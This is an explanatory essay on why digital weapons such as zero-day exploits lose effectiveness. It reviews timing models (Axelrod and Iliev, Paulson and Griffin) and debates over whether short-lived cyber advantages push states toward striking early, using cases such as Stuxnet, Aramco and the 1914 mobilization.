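# Short-lived digital military advantages and the incentive to use them early

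## How digital weapons work and why they stop working

Heartbleed was a programming error in OpenSSL, an encryption library that a large share of the world's web servers relied on. Until April 2014, anyone who knew of the error could read passwords and other private data from those servers' memory. That month OpenSSL's developers published a corrected version, and the method stopped working on every server where an administrator installed it.

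A digital weapon is software, or a method, that a state uses to disrupt, damage or destroy something through an opponent's computers. Many such weapons, like a Heartbleed attack, depend on some detail of the opponent's systems that the opponent can change, sometimes without knowing that it mattered. A broken cipher has the same weakness, since the enemy may switch to a new one. A lead in artificial intelligence may have it too, if rivals can close the gap within months. Strategists agree on these mechanics but disagree about how they affect the risk of war. Some think that a state whose weapon may not work next year will be tempted to use it this year, ideally before a rival can react. Others point out that using such a weapon is often the quickest way to lose it, and expect states to save it for an occasion that matters.

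### What a digital weapon consists of

A digital weapon relies on a vulnerability, a flaw in software or hardware that lets an outsider make a system do what its owner does not want. Such flaws are plentiful. *Time Sensitivity in Cyberweapon Reusability* (Hall 2017), a US Navy officer's master's thesis, cites an estimate of 20 flaws per thousand lines of code. Only some of those are useful to an attacker, but large systems have millions of lines. *Cyber (Dis)armament in Practice* (Benincasa 2026) attributes the continuing supply partly to markets, which tend to reward software makers more for shipping new features quickly than for security.

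An exploit is code or a method that takes advantage of a particular vulnerability. If the maker does not know of the vulnerability, no fix exists, and both the flaw and an exploit for it are called zero-days. Once the maker has released a patch, an update that removes the vulnerability, the exploit is called an N-day, and it still works against anyone who has not installed the patch. A zero-day is valuable mostly because few people know of it. Benincasa notes that public catalogues list hundreds of thousands of vulnerabilities, but researchers have seen attackers exploit only a small fraction of them; control over the information matters more than how severe a flaw appears. A state's stockpile is the set of exploits it keeps secret for later use.

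An exploit is of little use without access, meaning a way into the target's network, and a payload, the code that produces the effect once the attacker is inside. The payload may copy files, wipe disks or interfere with machinery. Hall adopts a model by the political scientist Trey Herr that has nearly the same parts: a propagation method, an exploit and a payload. Herr and his co-author Paul Rosenzweig use the word "cyberweapon" only when all three are present and the payload is destructive.

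The parts can take very different amounts of work. The hackers who attacked Ukraine's power grid on December 23, 2015, had spent many months studying the networks and collecting operators' login details. The attack cut power to more than 230,000 people for several hours. *The Strategic Promise of Offensive Cyber Operations* (Smeets, 2018) uses it as an example of an attack on an opponent's vital assets. Not every attack needs a software flaw. Attackers can also steal logins, deceive staff, find a badly configured system or come in through a supplier, and patches don't close those routes.

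A state can lose a digital weapon without losing its offensive capability, though the two losses are easy to confuse. Smeets (2022) counts people, exploits, tools, infrastructure and organization as the elements of that capability. A patch takes away one exploit, but the state still has the people who found it.

### How a weapon fails before anyone uses it

Rediscovery, the independent finding of the same vulnerability by someone else, is the obvious danger to a stockpile. Two companies found Heartbleed within days of each other. If the second finder reports a flaw and the maker patches it, every stockpiled exploit for it stops working on systems that install the patch. The holder of an exploit often cannot tell whether others have found the same flaw or whether the maker is about to release a fix. The risk to a stockpile therefore depends on how common rediscovery is, and it may take years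 to happen, since the zero-day exploits that Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart studied for the RAND Corporation lasted 6.9 years on average.

A flaw can disappear without anyone finding it. A programmer who rewrites a piece of code to make it faster may remove a vulnerability without noticing it was there. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) argues that just speeding up normal updates can disarm attackers by accident. The software's maker issues no security notice because it doesn't know the flaw existed, so the holder can go on counting an exploit that no longer works as part of the stockpile.

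The target may also replace its equipment. The vulnerability then remains in other people's systems, but that is of little use to a state that built its weapon for one radar network or one power company.

An attacker can lose access to a network even if its exploits stay secret. *The 4th in the 5th*, a blog post from Recorded Future, a company that tracks hacking groups, describes how an attacker needs only one weak machine to break in, but the defender then needs only one trace to detect the intrusion. Intruders can be discovered even when they do nothing, so a state that breaks into a network in peacetime to prepare for a war takes on a risk that grows with every month it waits.

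Regular testing would show the holder which weapons still work, but a realistic test can give the enemy the clue it needs to patch. The analysts Hichkad and Bowie, whose 2012 study Hall reviews, therefore concluded that the owner of a secret weapon must accept considerable doubt about whether it will work when needed. Hall objects that a wealthy state can build a faithful replica of the target and test there. A replica helps, but it is accurate only until the target changes, so the owner also needs up-to-date intelligence on the target. Getting that intelligence usually means keeping the access that the defender is trying to find.

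### How use gives a weapon away

Using the weapon starts a different process, which *Options for Persistence of Cyberweapons* (Hall and Rowe, 2018) describes step by step. The victim first has to notice the attack, which happens quickly if the power goes out and slowly if the intruder is only reading files. Then the victim's staff, the software maker or an outside response team has to work out how the intruder got in from whatever traces remain. The maker writes a patch and tests it, since a hasty fix can break other systems or open new holes. This alone may take days or weeks. Finally, somebody has to install the patch on each machine it is meant to protect. Two months after the Heartbleed patch, about half of the 600,000 websites at risk still lacked it.

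Defenders can sometimes protect themselves before the patch arrives. Once analysts have a sample of the hostile code, they can publish a signature, a distinctive string of bytes, and detection software elsewhere will flag anything that contains it. A signature is weaker protection than a patch because a capable attacker can disguise the code so that it no longer matches.

Once an exploit is discovered, patches and signatures go to everyone who runs the affected software, so a state that uses it on a minor target may lose it against the opponent it was saving it for. Specialists call an exploit "burned" when its use has revealed it and it no longer works. The discovery can also come from someone other than the victim. Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged equipment at Iran's Natanz uranium enrichment plant, came to light only after security researchers outside Iran began to analyze its code.

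Hall and Rowe distinguish between "single-use" and "perishable" digital weapons, terms that other writers often use interchangeably. A single-use weapon fails because someone used it, while a perishable one gradually loses its effect even if nobody does. The terms are not settled, since Hall's own thesis a year earlier had defined perishability as failure after first use. The distinction affects timing because owners have a reason to use a perishable weapon early but to hold a single-use weapon back. Most digital weapons are both perishable and single-use to some degree, in proportions that vary a good deal.

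A method can keep working after it becomes public. Russia shut off power in Ukraine twice, which Lohn cites as evidence that defenders who have suffered one attack may still fail to stop a similar one.

### Smeets's account of why some weapons last longer

In *A Matter of Time*, Smeets prefers the word "transitory", meaning that a cyberweapon can cause harm only for a limited period, which varies in length. He starts from security writer Bruce Schneier's idea of a "window of exposure" and marks six dates in a weapon's life. The table lists them alongside Hall and Rowe's history of a real flaw in Microsoft Office.

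| Date in Smeets's life cycle | The Office flaw |
|---|---|
| The vulnerability enters the code | Some time before July 2016 |
| Someone discovers it | July 2016, by the researcher Ryan Hanson |
| An attacker exploits it | January 2017 |
| The maker becomes aware of it | October 2016, when Hanson reported it |
| The public learns of it | April 7, 2017, from the security firm McAfee |
| The maker releases a patch | Later in April 2017 |

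The dates can fall in a different order from the one listed, and in this case Microsoft knew of the flaw about three months before the attacks began. It later said it had delayed the patch because it wanted a fix broad enough to cover similar methods. Two days after McAfee went public, an exploit was for sale on the black market. For anyone who had secretly held the flaw since the summer, the advantage was first exclusive, then shared, then public, all before a patch appeared.

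In Smeets's scheme, a weapon can be effective at any point between the first date and the last, but those dates apply only to the vulnerability, not to access or payload. A weapon can therefore fail well before the last date if the defender finds the intruder or replaces the machine. It can also keep working after the last date against targets that have not installed the patch.

Smeets then develops six propositions about what lengthens or shortens a weapon's life. They cover technical features (the type of vulnerability, the type of access and the payload) and the characteristics of the attacker and the defender.

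Of the technical features, the payload has the plainest effect on how long a digital weapon keeps working. If it takes down an entire system, the maker of the targeted product learns of the attack sooner, whereas an espionage tool may go unnoticed for much longer. Having more targets also raises the chance that a victim notices, although, as Hall observes in retelling the argument, a large pool also contains more people who never install patches, so some targets remain vulnerable. How long a vulnerability lasts depends largely on how easily the maker can fix it. An online update can remove a flaw in a web browser overnight, whereas a flaw in a chip's permanent memory lasts until someone replaces the chip. To gain access, an attacker may only need to send something over the internet at the moment of attack, or may have to maintain a foothold inside a closed network for years.

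A skilled attacker hides better, and a careful defender detects and patches sooner. Hall and Rowe say that armed forces should be careful defenders, but that a single administrator who installs a patch late or wrongly can leave an organization open. Some organizations also hold updates back until their own technicians have tested them, which is sensible but gives the attacker more time.

Smeets concludes that transitoriness favors great powers and changes how states cooperate on offensive operations and how they have to fund them. Money matters because a state that wants to be able to disable an opponent's forces in any of several theatres needs a separate capability for each, and Smeets argues elsewhere that such an arsenal takes constant effort to keep effective. He also suggests that transitoriness might explain why states have used destructive cyberweapons so much less than espionage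 tools, although a simple rule of "use it before it expires" would predict the opposite.

### Two kinds of use-or-lose pressure, and three terms from strategy

Use-or-lose pressure is the incentive to use a capability now because it may be gone later. The phrase covers two situations that have little in common.

A weapon's owner can feel pressure to use it early because the weapon may decay or because an enemy may destroy it. Lohn describes the first kind of pressure, in which one or a few simple defensive changes can make an offensive tool useless, so its owner has a motive to use it while it works. This pressure exists in quiet years as well as in crises, even if nobody is planning to attack the owner. The second kind is older and comes from nuclear strategy, where a government with missiles in known silos and warning of an incoming strike has minutes to launch them or lose them. An owner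 can reduce the pressure from decay by finding new exploits, since having a replacement makes it less urgent to use the old one. It has to hide or protect its existing weapons to reduce the pressure from a possible attack.

In a crisis, an opponent who expects an attack will tighten its defenses, and a warned defender can defeat many digital weapons quickly. This is still decay, only faster, but to the weapon's owner it may feel much like the missile case. For this reason, some scholars, among them Jason Healey and Robert Jervis, expect states to favor digital weapons for first strikes. Lohn also notes the opposite possibility, that a digital attack could release tension and help calm a crisis.

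Crisis instability exists when each side in a crisis would gain by attacking first. For example, if two neighboring states keep their air forces in the open, each can destroy the other's planes on the ground. Even if neither government wants war, each has a reason to attack because it worries that the other will attack first. The decay of digital weapons does not create this instability by itself. A state whose exploit will expire in the spring has a reason to use it by then, whatever its opponent is planning. A race to strike first arises only if striking early reduces the damage the attacker would otherwise suffer.

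A preemptive attack forestalls a blow that the attacker thinks is imminent. The usual example is Israel's strike on Egyptian airfields in June 1967, when Egyptian troops were massed in Sinai, although historians still argue about how imminent an Egyptian attack was. A preventive attack forestalls a later shift in power. Israeli aircraft bombed what Israel took to be a nuclear reactor in Syria in September 2007 because Israel feared that Syria could have a nuclear bomb years later, although no Syrian attack was imminent. The temptation to attack before a digital lead fades is mostly preventive, because the owner is worried about the future balance of power. It becomes preemptive only if the owner also believes that the enemy is about to strike.

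## A model of when to use a weapon that may stop working

*Timing of cyber conflict* (2014), by Robert Axelrod and Rumen Iliev, presents a small mathematical model for weighing the pressure to use a decaying exploit early against the risk that using it will expose it. The model is adapted from one of surprise that Axelrod published in 1979. A spy service that has turned an enemy agent faces much the same choice. It can save the double agent for an important deception, but the enemy may find out in the meantime.

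The model concerns a "resource," meaning whatever gets its owner into one target's computers. A resource can combine several exploits with an insider's help, and its owner may want it for spying or sabotage.

### The owner's choice

The model runs in periods of, say, a year. At the start of each period the owner sees the current stakes, s, which measure how much it would gain by using the resource now. The stakes are high in a war, moderate in a year when the target has a new technology worth stealing, and low when relations are quiet. The owner knows only how likely each level of stakes is for the next year.

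Two probabilities describe the resource. Persistence, P, is the chance that it still works next year if the owner leaves it alone. Stealth, S, is the chance that it still works next year if the owner uses it now. Use risks exposure, so S is normally lower than P. Despite its name, stealth can be high even when everyone notices the attack, as long as the victim cannot fix the weakness before the next one. Both probabilities depend on the target as well as the code, and are lower if the target patches promptly.

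The discount rate, w, reflects a preference for gains now over gains later. If w is 0.9, a gain next year counts for 90 percent of the same gain today.

The owner cannot choose the stakes, so its only decision is how high they must be before it uses the weapon. That level is the threshold, T, and G(T) is the average gain when the stakes reach it. Raising the threshold means the owner uses the weapon less often but gains more on average each time.

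Let V be the value of holding a working resource before the year's stakes are known. If the stakes reach the threshold, the owner collects G(T) on average and still has a working resource next year with probability S. If they fall short, it collects nothing and still has the resource with probability P. So:

V = Pr(s ≥ T) · [G(T) + wSV] + [1 − Pr(s ≥ T)] · wPV

V appears on both sides because an owner whose resource survives faces the same problem again next year. Solving for V gives:

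V = Pr(s ≥ T) · G(T) / [(1 − wP) + Pr(s ≥ T) · w(P − S)]

The top of the fraction is the expected gain in one year. The bottom is the rate at which the resource loses value. Its first part, 1 − wP, is the loss from decay and discounting, which occurs even if the owner never uses the resource. Its second part is the extra loss from use, weighted by how often the owner uses the resource. The best threshold makes V largest.

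The same algebra gives a more intuitive rule. Using the resource now cuts its chance of surviving from P to S, which reduces the owner's expected future gains by w(P − S)V. The owner should use it when the stakes exceed that loss.

### A die for the stakes

Suppose a die roll sets the stakes each year, so they are equally likely to be 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 or 6. Axelrod and Iliev set w at 0.9 and assume that use halves the chance of survival, so S = P/2.

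If P = 0.8, then S = 0.4. An owner who acts on a roll of 3 or higher acts in four years out of six and gains 4.5 on average each time, so the numerator is 4/6 × 4.5 = 3. The denominator is (1 − 0.72) + 4/6 × 0.36 = 0.52. This policy is worth 3 / 0.52 = 5.77, and no other threshold does better. If P = 0.2, the best policy is to act on any roll, which is worth 3.5 / (0.82 + 0.09) = 3.85.

| Lowest roll on which the owner acts | Chance of acting | Average gain | V at P = 0.8 | V at P = 0.2 |
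|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6/6 | 3.5 | 5.47 | **3.85** |
| 2 | 5/6 | 4.0 | 5.75 | 3.72 |
| 3 | 4/6 | 4.5 | **5.77** | 3.41 |
| 4 | 3/6 | 5.0 | 5.43 | 2.89 |
| 5 | 2/6 | 5.5 | 4.58 | 2.16 |
| 6 | 1/6 | 6.0 | 2.94 | 1.20 |

An owner who slightly misjudges the threshold loses almost nothing when P = 0.8, but one who waits for a 6 when P = 0.2 loses more than two-thirds of the resource's value.

The fast-decaying exploit is worth using on any roll, even if using it is certain to make it stop working. With P at 0.2 and S at zero, using it on any roll is worth 3.50, while waiting for a roll above 1 is worth 3.44. The risk of losing a weapon by using it is therefore a reason to wait only if the weapon would otherwise have lasted.

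Higher stealth also encourages early use. With P fixed at 0.8, raising S from 0.4 to 0.7 lowers the best threshold from 3 to 1, because an owner who can probably use the resource again loses little by using it when the stakes are low.

Real stakes are less even than a die. Major wars are rare, and an exploit that works in one may be worth far more than in an ordinary year. Axelrod and Iliev represent this by changing the six payoffs to 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. With P = 0.8 and S = 0.4, the sums are:

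| Lowest payoff for which the owner acts | Expected gain per year | Rate of loss | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63/6 = 10.50 | 0.28 + 0.36 = 0.64 | 16.4 |
| 2 | 62/6 = 10.33 | 0.28 + 0.30 = 0.58 | 17.8 |
| 4 | 60/6 = 10.00 | 0.28 + 0.24 = 0.52 | 19.2 |
| 8 | 56/6 = 9.33 | 0.28 + 0.18 = 0.46 | **20.3** |
| 16 | 48/6 = 8.00 | 0.28 + 0.12 = 0.40 | 20.0 |
| 32 | 32/6 = 5.33 | 0.28 + 0.06 = 0.34 | 15.7 |

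The owner should now wait for one of the top three outcomes, rather than one of the top four as before. When persistence is low, it has little reason to wait. At P = 0.2 the owner should pass up only the lowest payoff, and it gains almost nothing by doing so (11.55 against 11.54). But if the stakes are steeper, with each outcome worth ten times the one below it, the owner should wait for one of the top two even at P = 0.2.

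In general, low persistence favors early use, while low stealth and rare high stakes favor waiting. If the stakes never vary, as for a criminal who sells stolen card numbers, the attacker gains nothing by waiting.

Axelrod and Iliev cite a finding that suggests persistence can be high. Over three years, independent searchers rediscovered only about 3 to 5 percent of the vulnerabilities found in the Chrome and Firefox browsers. If exploits failed at a steady rate, the average life of 6.9 years in the RAND study would mean a P of roughly 0.86 a year. With that P, an owner in the die example would still wait for a roll of at least 3.

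### If more people search for flaws

Axelrod and Iliev used the model to predict the effects of a growing trade in zero-days. More searching for vulnerabilities makes rediscovery more likely, which lowers persistence. They therefore expected owners to lower their thresholds and use their exploits sooner. They also expected prices to fall, because supply grows and each exploit has a shorter expected life.

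AI has since allowed something close to a test of this prediction. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compares large US technology firms that received early access to an AI model for finding flaws with Chinese and Russian firms that did not. The US firms' disclosures more than doubled relative to the other firms', but the number of their vulnerabilities that attackers exploited did not change detectably. The number of zero-days did not change detectably either, though it should have risen if attackers were rushing to use up old stockpiles. This is weak evidence against the prediction, because the data can rule out a doubling of attacks but not a moderate rise. The data also cover only a few months, and a state that rushed to spy with its old exploits might go unnoticed for longer than that.

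The forum post *Will intelligence agencies and hackers be incentivized to burn their stockpiled 0-days*, written soon after the AI model's announcement in April 2026, gives four reasons why owners might not rush to use their exploits. AI may not find the same flaws that states have stockpiled. Owners may have seen the change coming, in which case the incentive to hurry began earlier. High-value uses may be worth so much more than ordinary ones (the steep payoffs above) that waiting still makes sense. Owners who expect AI to find them new exploits may also feel less urgency about using the old ones. But an owner that can easily replace an exploit also has less reason to save it. Axelrod and Iliev's equation does not include replacement, so it cannot show which effect is larger.

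The price prediction looks doubtful. Axelrod and Iliev reported that the most valuable zero-days could fetch over $100,000. Vlcek's *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities*, a post for the security company AISLE, puts the top price for a working attack on a modern smartphone at $9 million. A vendor's blog is a poor source on a secret market, and the two figures may not describe comparable goods. The reasoning also has a gap, because searching by brokers adds exploits to the market but searching by defenders removes them.

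### A rival, and stakes that move

The model has one decision-maker. The target may or may not patch, but it never attacks. *A Game Theoretic Model of Strategic Conflict in Cyberspace* (Schramm, Alderson and colleagues, 2012) has two players, who search for the same flaw in a zero-sum game. Whoever finds it can attack at once or keep developing a weapon that grows more damaging with time.

While only one side knows the flaw, waiting can be better than attacking at once. In one example, the weapon gains a point of value each period, up to five, and the rival has a 20 percent chance per period of finding the flaw. The best plan is to wait until the fifth period, when the weapon is fully developed. But once both sides know the flaw, both attack immediately, because whoever waits gives up its own gain and may still suffer the other's attack. Schramm and colleagues call a conflict over a single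 exploit "deterrence unstable" because the first attack leaves the victim nothing to retaliate with.

That result depends on strong assumptions. The model assumes that each side knows at once when the other has found the flaw, and that the game ends with the first attack, so nobody retaliates with missiles or sanctions. Schramm and colleagues acknowledge that such outside threats could deter an attack. They also mention that a player could patch the flaw and cancel everyone's weapons, but in their payoff table players can only attack or wait, even though a state with the weaker weapon might well prefer to patch.

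A rival can also give a government reason to hold off on using an exploit. *Expected Exploitability* (2021) includes a simulated game based on EternalBlue, an exploit stolen from the US National Security Agency. When the opponent probably had no working exploit of its own, the government's best choice was to hold off, because an attack could show the opponent how to build one.

Axelrod and Iliev also assume that the weapon's owner does not affect the stakes. They leave out the possibility that today's stakes shape tomorrow's, though they note that this would matter over very short intervals. A crisis is such an interval, and an attack in the middle of one may start the war that makes the stakes high. Waiting a week may bring a better occasion or a settlement, or it may give the opponent time to tighten its defenses.

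Retaliation can greatly change the best threshold. Suppose that every use in the original die game brings a response that reduces the attacker's payoff by 3. The six payoffs become −2, −1, 0, 1, 2 and 3, and at P = 0.2 the best threshold rises from a roll of 1 to a roll of 4. The owner now passes up half of all occasions, even though the exploit decays as fast as before.

"Use" in this model includes spying as well as attacks. Spying tools tend to have higher stealth than destructive ones and carry a smaller risk of retaliation, so they are better suited to early use at low stakes. A state that fears losing its access to a foreign ministry's network can start reading the ministry's email. The model can therefore predict a great deal of early use even when there is very little digital warfare, which is consistent with Smeets's observation that states have used destructive cyberweapons much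 less than espionage tools.

### Paulson and Griffin's rule of now or never

In *Better Timing of Cyber Conflict*, Paulson and Griffin object that the stakes are too vaguely defined to measure, and that every situation looks high-stakes in a polarized government. They also object that the model doesn't explicitly account for losses, such as the diplomatic damage after Germany learned of American spying on Angela Merkel's phone, and so may encourage use "early and often".

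Paulson and Griffin drop the threshold and look directly for the best date to use the weapon. A weapon first used on a given date earns a gain then, if it has survived the wait. In each later period, it earns a further gain if the victim has not discovered it and brings a loss if the victim has. The chance that it remains undiscovered shrinks by the factor S each period. They prove that if gains and losses stay constant or shrink steadily, the owner should use the weapon either immediately or never, because waiting brings no better opportunity.

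The model's result is very sensitive to the estimated loss. In the Stuxnet example, the assumed gain is 5 per period, the assumed loss is 2 per period after discovery, S = 0.8 and w = 0.9. Over an unlimited future, the discounted gains total about 17.9 and the losses 12.9, so immediate use is worth 5. If the loss per period is 3, the total loss rises to 19.3 and the owner should never use the weapon. A government would struggle to estimate diplomatic damage that precisely.

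Their equation also mistakenly applies the chance of surviving the wait only to the first gain, so a weapon that stopped working in storage would still produce gains in later periods. With constant gains and losses, correcting this doesn't change the rule, because waiting shrinks the total without changing its sign.

A second version lets the gain drift randomly up or down. In 10,000 simulated runs of ten periods, with P = 0.8 and S = 0.2, the best date was usually the last one when the gain moved in steps of 5, but came near the start when it moved in steps of 50. Paulson and Griffin infer that volatile gains favor early use, whereas in Axelrod and Iliev's model there is more reason to wait when the stakes vary more. The simulation is doubtful evidence against that result because it picks the best date for each run after seeing the whole run, while a real owner has to decide without knowing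 how the gain will change.

### How well the cases fit

Axelrod and Iliev illustrate their model with four episodes. Rathi (2014) reported in *New cyber-attack model helps hackers time the next Stuxnet* that Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, thought the model fitted past examples well. The computer scientist Eerke Boiten found the concepts useful, but pointed out on a University of Kent blog that Axelrod and Iliev never assign values to the variables or use the formula in the case studies.

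The model fits Stuxnet, the sabotage of Iran's enrichment plant, most easily. Axelrod and Iliev judge that it had low persistence, good stealth and very high stakes. All three favor early use, so this case is a weak test of the model because we can't tell from it which one mattered. Axelrod and Iliev rate persistence low because Stuxnet relied on four exploits. If each had a 90 percent chance of lasting the year, independently of the others, there would be only a 66 percent chance that all four would last. Boiten told Rathi that the model ignores this reliance on four vulnerabilities, any one of which Iran might have fixed, but P describes the persistence of the whole resource.

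The August 2012 attack on Saudi Aramco, the Saudi state oil company, which Axelrod and Iliev attribute to Iran, is harder to explain. It spread to 30,000 workstations but could not reach the company's critical systems, which were on isolated networks. Aramco noticed at once and finished cleaning up within four days. Such low stealth should favor waiting, yet errors in the code suggest that the attackers hurried. Axelrod and Iliev explain the haste by high stakes, since Iran presumably wanted to show audiences at home and abroad that it would not take Stuxnet passively. They may be right, but their only evidence of how high the stakes were is that Iran acted. Paulson and Griffin also infer the stakes from the attack. They calculate how large the gain must have been for immediate use to make sense, and conclude that Iran must have seen the gain as that large or as very uncertain.

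China's routine spying on American companies, which China denies, poses a similar difficulty. The stakes on an ordinary day are modest and alert targets often detect the intrusions, which are both reasons to save the tools. Axelrod and Iliev suggest that China expected the tools to expire soon, or expected careless targets not to notice. Paulson and Griffin's two versions give different results for this case. With constant gains, immediate use is best at any level of persistence. With gains that drift in small steps, immediate use is almost never best, even when Paulson and Griffin cut P from 0.8 to 0.2.

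The fourth episode involves trade rather than computers. On September 7, 2010, a Chinese trawler collided with a Japanese patrol ship near disputed islands, and Japan detained the captain. On September 21, China halted exports of rare earths, minerals that electronics and car makers need. China controlled 97 percent of world exports, and Japan released the captain within three days. Importers then began to invest in production elsewhere. Axelrod and Iliev conclude that China wasted a resource with high persistence and low stealth on a minor dispute. Paulson and Griffin agree, but they reach that conclusion by assuming an 80 percent chance each period that the gain from waiting will rise.

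Scholars have since disputed whether China really imposed a deliberate embargo in 2010. Even if it did, China kept more of its leverage afterward than Axelrod and Iliev supposed, because new mines and refineries take years to build. When China restricted rare-earth exports again in 2025, during a trade conflict with the United States, shortages stopped some car production lines abroad. If S was that high, China lost much less by using the resource in 2010 than they thought, and the decision would no longer clearly be a mistake under their own model.

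## The view that short-lived advantages push states to strike first

In a real crisis, a government faces an opponent that may be planning its own attack, unlike the owner in Axelrod and Iliev's model. Those who fear that digital weapons make war more likely argue that, once war seems close, a government will be reluctant to save a weapon that the enemy's technicians could disable at any moment. They add that each side will suspect the other of thinking the same way.

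### Schelling's reciprocal fear

The economist Thomas Schelling analyzed this kind of mutual suspicion in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), which became a chapter of his book *The Strategy of Conflict*. In his example, a man goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would prefer that the burglar leave. But either may shoot because he fears that the other is about to, and each knows that the other has the same fear. Schelling asked whether guessing about each other's guesses could turn a temptation too weak to make anyone shoot into a strong one.

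Schelling tested the idea with a small game. Peace is worth 1 to each side. A surprise attack is worth 0.5 to the attacker and −0.5 to the victim, and if both attack at once, each gets 0. Neither side wants to attack a peaceful opponent, since 0.5 is less than 1. Schelling then added a known chance that the opponent will attack anyway, irrationally or by mistake. Attacking becomes the better choice when that chance exceeds 50 percent. At 20 percent, holding back is worth 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.7, and attacking is worth 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. At 60 percent, holding back is worth 0.1 and attacking is worth 0.2.

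More generally, if the attacker gains h from a surprise attack and the victim loses h, a side does better to attack once it thinks its chance of being attacked is above 1 − h. When h is 0.8, that threshold is 20 percent. Anything that makes surprise more valuable, such as a secret way to blind the enemy's air defenses, therefore lowers the threshold.

However, fear doesn't build up gradually in this game. Two calm players who both know the odds have either enough reason to attack immediately or no reason at all. Schelling gets the spiral he wanted only by changing the assumptions. One way is to make the players nervous, so that each is more likely to shoot the more frightened he is. Another is to give them imperfect warning systems. A radar operator who needs less evidence to decide that a blip is a bomber and not a seagull will miss fewer real attacks, but is more likely to start a war by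 mistake. If one side lowers its standard of evidence, the other has more to fear and may lower its own. But Schelling also notes that an enemy on higher alert is harder to surprise, which can reduce the temptation to attack it.

Warning of an attack is especially poor in computer networks, because an intruder found inside a power company's network may be spying or preparing one. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020), an article on US-Chinese crises, mentions this ambiguity among scholars' reasons for expecting digital operations to make such crises less stable.

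In Schelling's game, advantages don't decay over time, so the players lose nothing by waiting. If both sides would rather attack, he suggests a forced delay during which they could reach a binding agreement. Each day of delay would hurt a side whose best weapon was about to stop working.

### When hacking calms a crisis and when it may not

Healey and Jervis give the fullest statement of this view in *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020). They call themselves pessimists but concede a good deal to the optimists. They argue that whether digital attacks lead to escalation depends on how close the two states already are to war, and they describe four mechanisms.

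In fairly peaceful times, hacking works as a "pressure release" because a leader who feels obliged to respond to a provocation can order a digital attack that kills nobody and may stay secret. In June 2019, Donald Trump called off airstrikes on Iran because they might have caused about 150 casualties, but he let a digital attack go ahead, and Iran did not respond with violence.

Under the mechanism Healey and Jervis call "spark," hacking itself causes the crisis. They argue that digital conflict has intensified for forty years. Part of their evidence is the growth of the US military's central cyber force, which had no people in 1988, 25 in 1998, about 900 in 2011 and at least 6,200 in 2018. Those numbers measure investment, and a growing internet would have needed more people even if nobody had become more hostile. Healey and Jervis answer this objection with Russia's interference in the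 2016 US election. Breaking into email accounts was already ordinary in 1998, but releasing the emails to influence an election was new. The example suggests that Russia was willing to take more risk, though one case can't establish a forty-year trend. They ask skeptics to accept only that digital conflict may be intensifying.

"Pull out the big guns" applies to crises that start over something else, such as territory. With more at stake, governments will try riskier digital attacks, and victims will be less willing to tolerate them. The usual reasons for restraint, such as doubt about whether an attack will work and reluctance to reveal an exploit, will matter less.

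Healey and Jervis's idea of an "escalation inversion" bears most directly on when states attack. They argue that the features that make digital attacks fairly safe in quiet times also make them tempting when war looks likely. An attack that causes no deaths and can be reversed may seem a modest step, so leaders may approve it earlier than they would approve bombing.

Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider found that Americans were much less willing to retaliate with force for a digital attack than for a conventional attack that did the same damage. Optimists take this as a sign that people distinguish hacking from war. Healey and Jervis worry that a foreign government could read it as permission to strike first. That government might badly misjudge how a president would respond during a crisis, and a failed attack could provoke as much backlash as a successful one.

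### Short shelf life and the torpedoes at Pearl Harbor

Healey and Jervis add that the short shelf life of digital weapons may force states into use-or-lose choices once they expect a conflict. They compare this to Japan's situation in December 1941. The Japanese navy had adapted its aerial torpedoes to run in shallow water, and the American battleships at Pearl Harbor had no nets to protect them because US officers thought the harbor too shallow for such an attack. If the Americans had learned of the new torpedoes, they could have put up nets. If war seemed inevitable, Japan had good reason to use its advantage before the Americans could counter it.

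The comparison explains how Japan attacked better than it explains why Japan went to war. Japan did so mainly because of its war in China, the American oil embargo and the prospect of a much larger US fleet within a few years. The torpedoes helped make one plan feasible and gave Japan a reason to keep it secret and carry it out at the start of the war.

Healey and Jervis also draw on the RAND analyst Albert Wohlstetter, who warned in the 1950s about American nuclear bombers on bases close to the Soviet Union. The bombers threatened the Soviet Union but were easy to destroy on the ground, so Soviet leaders would have had a reason to attack them early in any crisis. Healey and Jervis think a country with powerful digital weapons and weak defenses creates a similar temptation, particularly if its generals boast about the weapons.

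An exploit is more like the torpedoes than the bombers. Its owner can keep copies in several places, so an enemy would have more success patching its own systems than trying to destroy the exploit.

### Five reasons why digital conflict may feed on itself

All of this matters more if each hostile act tends to produce a worse one, which Healey and Jervis call positive feedback. In 1978 Jervis had described rivalries as "doubly dangerous" when attack has the advantage over defense and neither side can tell the two apart. He and Healey now call digital conflict perhaps "quintuply dangerous," for five reasons:

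1. States believe that attacking and taking the initiative bring an advantage, whether or not they really do.
2. A defender has trouble telling an attack from spying, sabotage, defense or preparation for some future war.
3. Entry is cheap, so many states and private groups take part, unlike in the two-sided Cold War.
4. States use these capabilities all the time, secretly and with little fear of punishment, instead of keeping them in an arsenal.
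5. Networks are so complex that even experts can't reliably predict what an attack will do, and leaders understand them less well than the experts.

None of these five features is the short shelf life of exploits. The belief that taking the initiative brings an advantage is the one most closely tied to striking first, while poor warning produces the false alarms in Schelling's model. The other three mainly make accidents and misunderstandings more likely. A conflict could have all five features even if every exploit lasted for decades, so evidence for them does not show that short shelf life causes early attacks.

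Schelling concluded that a player might even gain by paying to improve the enemy's alarm system, because an enemy who is sure of not being surprised has less reason to shoot. Healey and Jervis raise a similar possibility for computer networks. China is worse than the United States at identifying who has attacked it, and better identification might make it less fearful. But they consider it unthinkable that the United States would help China detect American hackers.

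### The railway timetables of 1914

Healey and Jervis suggest that digital weapons could play the role in a third world war that mobilization timetables played in the first. The historian Francis Gavin examines that comparison in detail in *Crisis Instability and Preemption*.

Germany expected to fight France and Russia together. It planned to send most of its army west by rail, defeat France quickly and then move the troops east, while a smaller force and the Austro-Hungarian army held off the Russians. This could work only if Germany mobilized faster than France and much faster than Russia. Once any of the powers began to mobilize, the others had to follow or risk defeat. The plans required moving hundreds of thousands of men on rigid schedules, so the plans were hard to stop and left diplomats little time.

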